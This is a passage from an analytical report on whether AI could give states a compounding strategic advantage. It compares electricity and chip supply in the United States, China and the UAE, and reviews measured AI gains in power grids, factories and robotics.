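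Downes and Glaser doubt that states often make concessions to avoid a nuclear threat that no one has made yet. They argue that such concessions would have to be large, so historians would have noticed them, and that a target would do better to wait and see whether the threat came. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, which few leaders would use over something minor, but much less so for trade or technology, where a government can give in on a tariff or a supplier without anyone recording a dispute.

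### From nuclear weapons to AI and industry

Whether these results apply to AI depends on what the AI lets a state do. Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument implies that nuclear weapons are a bad guide to weapons that can seize territory with little loss of life. If automated factories gave a state a huge army of drones and robots, it could threaten to take what it wanted without killing millions of civilians or losing many of its own soldiers. Such threats should succeed more often than nuclear ones.

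But threats backed by overwhelming conventional strength have often failed. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001, although the United States could defeat either of them. Iraq left only after losing a war, so its refusal appears in the data as a failed threat, even though the United States and its allies got the outcome they wanted. Strategic advantage, as defined here, includes outcomes a state obtains by fighting, so studies of threats leave out part of the benefits of superiority.

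A rival with nuclear weapons is a harder problem, because even a way to find or intercept its warheads might not make the leader safer. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a state may get better peace terms by improving its ability to strike first, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

Both large data sets also end in 2001, before cyberattacks and drones became common and before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich 2026) reports that German researchers' index of Russia's nuclear statements and other countries' responses up to June 2023 ran to 257 pages. Western governments armed Ukraine despite these statements, but fear of escalation delayed some of the weapons, a delay that is a success for deterrence more than for compellence.

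A secret AI capability would resemble Downes and Glaser's surprise cases. For example, a rival might start a confrontation over Taiwan without knowing that the other side could disable its air defences, and would have to reconsider when it found out. The capability might work very well the first time, but the leader would have to reveal it to make the threat believable. Its rivals could then look for defences and decide more carefully which disputes to enter.

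## Electricity and computing capacity in the United States, China and the Gulf

A state's electricity and chips limit how much AI it can run. China is far ahead of the United States in electricity but far behind in chips, so predictions about which country will win tend to depend on which resource people think is scarcer.

### Electricity supply

China generated 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. That was about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States generated, which implies a US total of around 4,400 TWh. The United States still generates about 1.7 times as much per person.

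China is also adding capacity much faster. Its National Energy Administration counted 543 GW of new capacity in 2025, according to The Business Times' *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*. The United States added 53 GW of large generators and batteries, according to a blog post, Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The difference in energy is smaller than this ten-to-one ratio, because 434 GW of the Chinese total was wind and solar. But even if those wind and solar farms average only a sixth of their maximum output, they will supply about 630 TWh a year, a seventh of what the United States generates.

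Projections of how much generating capacity China will add differ widely. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 GW, or 300 GW a year, which is little more than half the 2025 rate. The research company BloombergNEF expects more than 3,400 GW over five years, or more than 680 GW a year, which is about a quarter above the 2025 rate.

Much of the gap arises because one number is a government target and the other is a forecast. Chinese planners often set targets they expect to beat. In 2020 the government promised at least 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and the country had that much by 2024. BloombergNEF uses a model to estimate what power companies will find profitable to build. It also usually measures solar panels by their direct-current output, which is higher than the grid-side figure in Chinese statistics, so part of the gap is probably a difference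 in units.

BloombergNEF's forecast for China could still be too high. Chinese developers hurried to finish solar farms in the first half of 2025, before the government stopped guaranteeing a price for their electricity, so 2025 may have been an unusually busy year. If China kept building at the 2025 rate, it would add about 2,700 GW by 2030. Even if it added only 1,500 GW, that would be two and a half times the roughly 600 GW that BloombergNEF expects the United States to add.

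### What data centres use

Data centres in China and the United States use similar amounts of electricity. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts data centre consumption in China at 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the national total. For the United States, it cites a government laboratory's estimate of 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent.

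Projections for 2030 disagree badly. BloombergNEF's are percentages, which the table converts to amounts using the national totals that Li's figures imply.

| Projected data-centre use in 2030 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Figures in Li's article | 649 TWh (11.8%) | About 800 TWh (6%) |
| BloombergNEF | About 380 TWh (almost 7%) | About 270 TWh (2%) |

Li's two figures add up to about 1,450 TWh. The International Energy Agency expects only about 950 TWh worldwide, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026) in the state magazine Beijing Review. BloombergNEF's projections fit the agency's total much better. Chinese officials may count more kinds of building as computing centres, or may be projecting what they hope to build.

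Even the higher figure wouldn't strain China much. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Fortune (2025) that China's electricity demand grows every year by more than Germany's annual consumption, which is about 500 TWh. An increase of 630 TWh for data centres over five years would be little more than one year's ordinary growth. In the United States, demand had hardly grown for two decades. BloombergNEF expects data centres to cause 38 percent of US demand growth between 2024 and 2030, compared with 6 percent in China.

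### Waiting for a connection

The United States has plenty of gas, sun and wind, but connecting a new power station or data centre to the grid takes years. Grid operators must first study how each one would change the flow of electricity, and they generally take applications in order of arrival. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median wait to connect a power station rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

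Electrical equipment is also in short supply. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, the wait for a transformer has grown from 24–30 months to four or five years, and nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centres planned for 2026 face delays or cancellation. China is the largest producer of this equipment, so the United States partly depends on its rival to relieve the shortage.

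Li cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grid operators will serve only about 28 percent of more than 1,000 GW of requests from data centres. This may overstate the shortage, because developers often apply in several places for one project, and 28 percent would still be about 280 GW. By comparison, Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, and it has an interest in a high estimate because it wants the government to speed up permits.

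Fishman calls connecting new data centres to the grid in China "a non-issue". Goldman Sachs analysts expect the country to have spare capacity by 2030 equal to more than three times the world's data-centre demand. The government also steers AI training towards western provinces, where, according to *The Race to Power AI*, building and running a data centre costs 50 to 70 percent of what it does in the east. Coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity Chinese data centres use.

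### Who has the computing capacity

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, based this October 2026 estimate on customs records and Chinese production. The Council of Economic Advisers found a similar American share, 74 percent, using a list of known computer clusters that covers only a small part of the world's total. The American figure is more believable because two such different methods roughly agree.

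Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100 equivalents. At that pace, having about seven times as much compute as a rival amounts to a lead of some 20 months. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American companies to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, or 2 percent of American GDP.

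China's share is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that verified Chinese clusters give only a lower bound on the country's computing capacity. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these. In November 2026, the American government announced licensing rules for large rentals of this kind.

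### How many chips each side can make

China looks much weaker in new chips than in installed ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, and the best does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. In H100 equivalents, the forecast is about 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

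Other companies widen the gap. Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China's other chip designers, such as Cambricon, compete with Huawei for the same scarce parts.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

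These estimates measure how much arithmetic the chips can do, which is where Huawei is weakest. How fast the chips can move data often limits a model that is answering questions. By that measure, Huawei's output in 2028 would still be only about 3 percent of Nvidia's if it relied entirely on Chinese memory.

The American lead in chips depends partly on foreign manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the leading AI chips, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make most of the memory. TSMC has begun producing in Arizona, but a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the American supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, because Chinese industry uses so many chips.

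### China's domestic clusters

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems joins 384 chips with fast optical links, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72. Huawei plans a system with 8,192. At that size, data travelling between distant chips has to share crowded links, so the system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well its software does this.

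Satellite photographs of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, allow an independent check on what the company has built. Epoch AI's researchers measured the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts in August 2026. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, it is one of the largest data centres in China but has only about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. By early 2028 the site's power should double, but its compute should rise by only about three quarters.

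The evidence for other Chinese clusters is weaker. Li visited a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators in Zhengzhou and reports that it could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for running AI models. As of August 2026, it had been running for just over a month. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can train large models. In 2025, DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help.

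### Which input runs short

A country's compute is limited by whichever runs out first, its chips or its electricity. Suppose a leader has 10 GW for AI and enough chips to use all of it. Its rival has 30 GW but uses chips that do only a third as much work per watt.

| | Power supply | Power its chips can use | Compute per GW | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 GW | 10 GW | 1 | 10 |
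| Rival with plenty of chips | 30 GW | 30 GW | ⅓ | 10 |
| Rival short of chips | 30 GW | 3 GW | ⅓ | 1 |
| The same rival with twice the power supply | 60 GW | 3 GW | ⅓ | 1 |

With plenty of chips, the rival can match the leader's compute by using three times as much electricity. If it has only enough chips to use 3 GW, it gets a tenth of the leader's compute, and building more power stations doesn't help.

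China today is in the third row. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the Horinger study, says that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's. To match 10 GW of American chips, China would need 25 GW, which it could easily supply. The extra electricity would not cost much either. The newsletter ruima reports a comparison in which electricity for a Huawei system costs about 40 percent more than the American figure for the same amount of computing, even though Chinese electricity is cheaper.

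China is far from running out of power for AI chips. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, not counting cooling. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would use less than 2 GW. Matching Nvidia's output for the year with such chips would take about 48 GW, or some 420 TWh if they ran all year. That is about 4 percent of what China generates. China could find that much electricity within a few years, but it can't make 26 times as many chips.

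In the United States, the limits set by chips and power are much closer together. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 need about 15 GW if each uses 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If 72 percent of them go to the United States, they need nearly 11 GW there, before counting chips from Google and others. That is close to the 12 GW of data centres planned for the year. Nearly half of those data centres are facing problems, so some chips could sit unused until power is available.

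Well-informed people disagree about whether power or chips limit AI more because the main constraint has shifted over time. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, found that power was the usual constraint in 2024 and 2025 but that chips were the tighter one by May 2026. Microsoft was most worried about energy in late 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth. Right now, again, it's chips". TSMC was running its most advanced production lines at or above their planned capacity and had reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia for more.

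CNAS also points out that renting an H100 had become more expensive than it was several years earlier. This shows that compute is scarce, but not whether the shortage is of new chips or of places to plug them in, since either would make a chip that is already installed and connected more valuable. TSMC's full factories are better evidence of a chip shortage.

### Will electricity decide the contest?

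Several of the best-known people in the AI industry think China's electricity supply could give it an advantage over the United States. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that electricity was the limiting factor for AI, according to The Business Times. He predicted that soon, possibly before the end of the year, more chips would be produced than could be powered, except in China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, stressed in December 2025 that China has twice as much energy as the United States. OpenAI warns that the United States can't keep its advantage in AI if its "electron gap" with China persists.

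All of them have interests in the matter. Musk sells batteries and needs power for his data centres, OpenAI wants faster permits, and Huang had been asking Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips to China, a request that is easier to defend if chips don't decide the outcome. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also assumes that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing, though OpenAI has supported some of CSIS's research on AI.

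Epoch AI's researchers argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. *The real bottleneck*, a blog post by fullmetalresearcher that draws on the newsletter, says this is mainly because companies that spend so much on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

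Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $40,000. If it uses 2.5 kilowatts in all, five years of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $8,800. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by 18 percent, or less if the building and the network were included. Leaving the chip idle for one of its five years would waste $8,000, a fifth of its price. A company should therefore be willing to pay nearly double for electricity if that gets its chips running a year sooner.

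Companies are already doing this by putting generators next to their data centres. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, counts 75 GW of firm orders for such equipment, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026. Equipment on order is not yet generating electricity, though, and SemiAnalysis gives a figure of only about 3 GW of data-centre capacity for the end of 2026. Its forecast of American supply includes no new gas power stations on the grid until 2028.

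Data centres could also make better use of the existing grid. American grids have enough power stations for the hottest and coldest days, so a lot of capacity is unused for most of the year. Researchers at Duke University calculated that the grid could take about 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their annual electricity at peak times, equivalent to switching everything off for 22 hours (Kaufman, 2025). The study left out local limits on transmission lines, so the real figure is lower. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, also argue that limits on the grid don't mean that data centres will go without power.

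Paying more has limits. Manufacturers can build only so many turbines and transformers, so a company that outbids another gets its equipment sooner by making others wait longer. Voters may also object. Data centres had added at least $15 a month to a typical household's electricity bill in Ohio by the summer of 2025, according to Fortune, and they became an issue in the 2026 congressional elections. After winning those elections, Democrats prepared tougher rules to protect consumers from rising electricity prices.

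The power shortage could be severe. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 49 GW short by 2028. At half a kilowatt per H100 equivalent, the ratio in CSIS's projections, this would idle about 98 million H100 equivalents, roughly as many as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make that year. But most of the chips from earlier years would still be running, including 23 million H100 equivalents from 2026 alone, while Huawei would be making about 1 million a year from Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make about 11 million.

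Heffernan believes that energy will decide the contest, yet he estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. For the next few years, an American power shortage would slow the growth of the American lead but would not let China overtake it. American policy could narrow the lead more quickly than Chinese power stations could. CFR estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips in a year, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

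Electricity could matter much more in the 2030s. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, but it calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory production expanded very rapidly. If China's chip output kept growing after that and the American electricity supply didn't, China's position would be closer to the second row of the table, where extra electricity makes up for less efficient chips.

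A large lead in compute also hasn't given the United States an equally large lead in models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimated that Chinese developers were only about six months behind the most innovative Western ones, although China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. The compute gap may affect how many copies of a model each country can run more than how good its best model is.

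### What energy buys the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has oil, gas, sunshine and capital, but it makes no advanced chips. The four reactors it ordered from South Korea supply about a quarter of its electricity. In May 2025 the country agreed with the United States to build a 5 GW computing campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company, is building the first large part, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others.

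Chips have arrived much more slowly than the plans suggest. In November 2025 the American government let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, under strict security conditions described by IBS Electronics, a components seller. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips use about 88 megawatts. That is less than 2 percent of the planned campus's power capacity, which is enough for about 2 million such chips. Until Washington approves more chips, building more Emirati power stations will not increase the country's computing capacity.

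Rankings that put the Gulf states near the top in AI mostly count planned computing capacity. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100 equivalents, more than twice as many as Stanford HAI counts in the whole world, so its figures must include unbuilt sites. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe, including the Gulf states, will together have only about 11 percent of the world's compute in 2031.

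The UAE has the energy to host chips for American companies that can't get grid connections at home, and CNAS recommends exporting chips to friendly countries partly for this reason. Hosting them earns the UAE money, provides some computing for its own use and gives Washington a reason to care about its security. Abu Dhabi has also trained its own models, such as Falcon in 2023, but none has stayed close to the frontier.

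The United States has gained more influence over the UAE than the UAE has over the United States. The Emirati company G42 agreed under American pressure to remove Huawei's equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. India escaped similar pressure over reactor fuel because France was willing to sell it. The UAE has no such alternative for now. Huawei has shelved sales of its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

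American companies have other places to build if the UAE asks for too much. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommends that Washington replace its separate deals in the Gulf with a common framework for AI infrastructure abroad, which would make it even easier to compare host countries. The Gulf is also a risky place for expensive equipment. During the war in Iran in April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, although it probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion.

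## AI at work in power systems and factories

A lead can compound only if AI helps produce more electricity and more goods, which is step 3 of the argument. AI already saves energy in some power stations and factories, usually a few percent. These savings are useful to the owners but far smaller than the effects in growth models, where machines build the next machines.

### Measured savings

The table shows results from plants and grids that use AI. The steel and cement figures come from *Energy and AI*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025). The companies in the last column reported the other figures.

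| Use | Where | Effect | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a steel plant | Luxembourg | 3% less energy | ArcelorMittal, the owner |
| Running a cement plant | Czechia | 2.2% less energy, 4.1% lower fuel costs | Heidelberg Materials, the owner, and two suppliers |
| Running coal and gas power stations | 26 American plants | About 1% better fuel efficiency | Vistra, the owner, and its consultant McKinsey |
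| Forecasting wind power | 700 MW of American wind farms | Electricity worth about 20% more | Google, which buys the electricity |
| Forecasting solar power a day ahead | Britain | Forecasts about a third more accurate | National Grid, the grid operator |

Everyone listed in the last column had a reason to report good news, and companies seldom publish projects that failed, so the average effect is probably smaller than reported. The 20 percent gain from wind forecasting came without any increase in electricity output, and it overstates what AI added. Google compared its AI forecasts with promising the grid nothing in advance, so the figure includes the value of having any forecast at all.

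Solar forecasts help a grid operator predict demand, because the operator sees the output of rooftop panels only as a drop in the electricity households buy. With better forecasts, it can keep fewer gas plants running in reserve.

Maintenance teams use AI to detect vibrations or temperatures that suggest a part is about to fail. AVEVA, which sells such software, says that Duke Energy, an American electricity company, saved more than $30 million by finding one damaged turbine in time, but other owners can't predict their own savings from a single case. The IEA estimates that AI could cut the cost of operating and maintaining power stations by up to 10 percent if companies everywhere adopted today's tools.

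Siemens, Nvidia and Schneider Electric cite much larger effects at some plants, which used 25 to 42 percent less energy per unit of output. But these plants also introduced other technology, such as robots and computer simulations of the whole factory, so it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI.

Grid operators are more cautious. In an IEA survey of operators in 13 countries, nearly 70 percent used AI to plan maintenance and operations, 54 percent to plan new lines, and only 23 percent to run the grid in real time. Their caution is reasonable because a mistake can black out a city, AI systems sometimes produce solutions that are physically impossible, and regulators require operators to explain their decisions afterwards.

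### What AI could free on the grid

The IEA estimates that existing power lines could carry an extra 115 to 175 GW worldwide, which is also a potential figure. A line heats up as it carries more electricity, so operators usually set a fixed limit that is safe in hot, still weather. With dynamic line rating, they measure actual conditions and raise the limit when it is cold or windy. A typical line can then carry 20 to 30 percent more for about 90 percent of the year.

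Dynamic line rating has saved companies money. PPL, an electricity company in Pennsylvania, saved $65 million in one year on a single congested line. Arva, a Norwegian company, avoided a €30 million line upgrade when it connected a wind farm.

The IEA's report says that dynamic line rating does not necessarily rely on AI, though a shorter summary, *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, credits AI with the full 175 GW of extra capacity. Sensors and a willingness to change the rules provide most of that capacity, and AI can help operators decide how to use it. The French grid operator thinks it would get the most benefit from equipping only about 20 lines.

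Extra line capacity also generates no electricity. It helps a country that has power stations in the wrong places or can't connect new ones, so it would help the United States more than a country that is simply short of power. The IEA also estimates that if AI helped owners run every plant for four years longer, 435 GW that would otherwise close by 2035 could stay open. That would be very useful during a shortage, though about half of it is coal and gas.

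### Reactors, materials and fusion

Everstar (2026), a company that sells AI to the nuclear industry, says its software turned a government safety analysis into sections of a reactor licence application in one day, instead of the usual four to six weeks. The company says expert reviewers praised the result, but it hasn't shown that a regulator would approve a reactor any sooner.

A month saved on drafting is small compared with the rest of the process. The American regulator took almost three and a half years to review the first design by NuScale, a company that develops small reactors. NuScale got its approval, but in 2023 it cancelled its first project because of two problems that faster paperwork would not have solved. The expected cost had risen, and too few towns wanted the electricity.

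In materials research, AI proposes candidates much faster than chemists can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals, of which it considered about 380,000 stable enough to be worth trying. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Microsoft and an American government laboratory had a more practical result. They used AI to narrow 32 million candidates to 18, then made one and tested it in a battery. The material might need up to 70 percent less lithium than existing ones, but going from a working sample to factory production would take much more work.

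The long delay between invention and widespread use is the main problem. The IEA calculates that energy technologies such as solar panels and lithium-ion batteries took more than 30 years on average to go from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. AI could shorten the search for new technologies and help find faults in factories, but companies would still have to build those factories and show buyers that a battery lasts ten years.

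Some of the best-documented results come from fusion. A fusion reactor joins light atoms in an extremely hot gas, or plasma, which magnets have to hold in place. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system had controlled the shape of the plasma in a reactor in Lausanne. Two years later, a team led from Princeton used AI on a reactor in San Diego to predict a common instability 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. These are advances in control, but they have not yet added to the energy supply because no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

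### Government programmes in China and the United States

China's economic planning commission and National Energy Administration issued an "AI plus energy" plan in September 2025. They want at least five specialised AI models in wide use by 2027 in power grids, power stations, coal mining, and oil and gas. They also want at least ten demonstration projects that other companies can copy, and about a hundred typical uses. The plan's goal for 2030 is for China to lead the world in AI for energy.

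Most of these targets count tools and projects, so a province could meet its share without generating any more electricity. Before the plan, State Grid, China's largest grid company, was already using AI to schedule maintenance and inspect photographs of its equipment, but the IEA report that describes this doesn't include how much it saved. Still, if Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, a plan to get hundreds of companies using similar tools could be worth more than a few impressive inventions.

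The American programme, the Genesis Mission, sets more ambitious targets. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports that the Department of Energy wants to halve the time it takes to deploy reactors, cut operating costs by more than half and decide on grid connections up to 100 times faster. These targets are better than counting projects because the department can check them against actual dates and costs.

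The results so far are mostly organisational. ANS's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the order gave the department 270 days to show that a shared research platform worked on at least one problem. In July 2026 the department presented the platform, which gives scientists access to AI models, simulations and laboratory data. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. By October the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

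The largest of the July awards is $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster and cheaper to build. That is about one six-hundredth of what the two new reactors at Vogtle cost. If the research made the next such pair 1 percent cheaper, it would save several times the award, but the researchers have just started.

Funding for the Genesis Mission is also uncertain. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 government agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. But both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, told FedScoop that "we're limited". He also disputed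 reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

One of the Genesis targets may be achievable without much AI. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, tested software that repeated a connection study in 10 days, about 70 times faster than the original, which took nearly two years. The software automates conventional calculations of how electricity flows. However, the original study was slow partly because developers kept withdrawing projects, which forced engineers to start again. Faster calculations only partly solve that problem.

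### Who is installing robots

Factories around the world installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
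| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States. Installations rose especially sharply in its metal and machinery industry, by 44 percent to 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Those factories make the equipment that other factories need, so robots there contribute more directly to expanding industrial capacity than robots that assemble phones. Chinese suppliers sold 55 percent of the robots installed in China.

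China has fewer robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, Japan, Germany or South Korea. The IFR counts 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in China, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. China therefore has a lot of room to automate, but it still depends on a very large workforce.

South Korea is a useful test of whether automation speeds itself up. It has the most robots per worker of these countries, but has installed roughly 31,000 a year since 2019 with no upward trend. Worldwide, the number of working robots grew 9 percent in 2025, a rate that doubles the stock in about eight years. Binder's model of a fully automated economy gives a doubling time of about one year. The IFR expects installations to grow 9 percent in 2026 and then about 7 percent a year until 2029, so it isn't predicting an acceleration.

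These statistics don't measure AI directly. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed, and a factory could have bought many of them 20 years ago. AI matters more for robots that have to handle unfamiliar objects.

### Humanoids and factories without workers

Humanoid robots are still rare in factories. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, roughly 2 percent of the number of industrial robots, and many went to laboratories, shows and training centres. Figure, an American manufacturer, says its robots did one task at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or a little over one a minute. UBTech, a Chinese competitor, said in early 2026 that its humanoids were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people in tasks such as stacking boxes.

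A robot that works half as fast as a person can still be worth buying if it works two or three shifts without someone standing nearby to restart it. The companies publish little about how often their robots need restarting.

A few factories run with hardly anyone inside. At FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji, robots have been building other robots since 2001 and can work unattended for up to 30 days. Xiaomi says its phone factory in Beijing can run day and night without people on the production lines and make 10 million phones a year.

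A factory that runs without workers on the floor can be the last and easiest part of a long supply chain to automate. FANUC's plant has existed for a quarter of a century without starting an industrial explosion. Its robots assemble parts that people elsewhere helped to make, from metal that people helped to mine, and the company still employs around 10,000 people. Xiaomi likewise buys its chips, screens and cameras from suppliers.

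People still do much of the work that varies from day to day, such as repairing machines, setting up lines for new products, and handling soft or tangled things like cables. In 2018 Tesla tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3, but one robot kept failing to pick up the glass fibre mats it was meant to place on battery packs. Elon Musk admitted that Tesla had automated too much and wrote that "humans are underrated". AI has since made robots much better at seeing and gripping, but power station construction sites are harder for them to work in than car factories.

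### One turn of the loop

Building the data centre can be the quick part of the loop. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in an empty factory.

Building the power supply for a data centre takes years. The IEA estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the agency's 2026 report, reports waits of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The wait for memory chips is one to two years, so the data centre itself may also be delayed.

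How much time AI could save depends on which delays overlap. If a company orders equipment on the day it applies for permits, then

total time = the longer of (permits + construction) and (wait for equipment + installation)

The table applies this to three projects. The waits for turbines and transformers come from the IEA, and the other numbers are rough illustrations. The last column shows the result if AI speeds up studies and permits tenfold.

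| Years | Studies and permits | Construction | Equipment and installation | Total now | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas power station | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Transmission line | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Reactor | 4 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 7.4 |

AI saves no time on the gas power station, because the company is waiting for a turbine. It saves four years on the transmission line, where paperwork is the main delay, and less than that on the reactor.

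Expecting permits to come ten times faster is optimistic, because much of the delay comes from public hearings, lawsuits and landowners who don't want a power line across their fields. AI can summarise thousands of objections in an hour, but opponents can also use it to write them.

Robots might eventually help turbine manufacturers produce more, but the manufacturers must first want to expand. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that gas turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. Manufacturers have been careful about building new factories because they remember that orders collapsed after a similar boom around 2000. A government could persuade them to expand by guaranteeing orders, which would probably help more at the moment than better AI.

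Gas plants built next to data centres avoid the wait for a grid connection, but their developers must still wait for turbines. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 GW of such projects in the United States, though satellite images show that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. The IEA also calculates that, to be reliable, each site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its data centre uses.

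AI can increase computing capacity much faster by improving software than by improving power stations. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign work to Google's computers, freeing 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, thanks to better software and chips. Human engineers made most of those improvements, but if AI made even a tenth of them, it would have contributed far more than it has to power stations.

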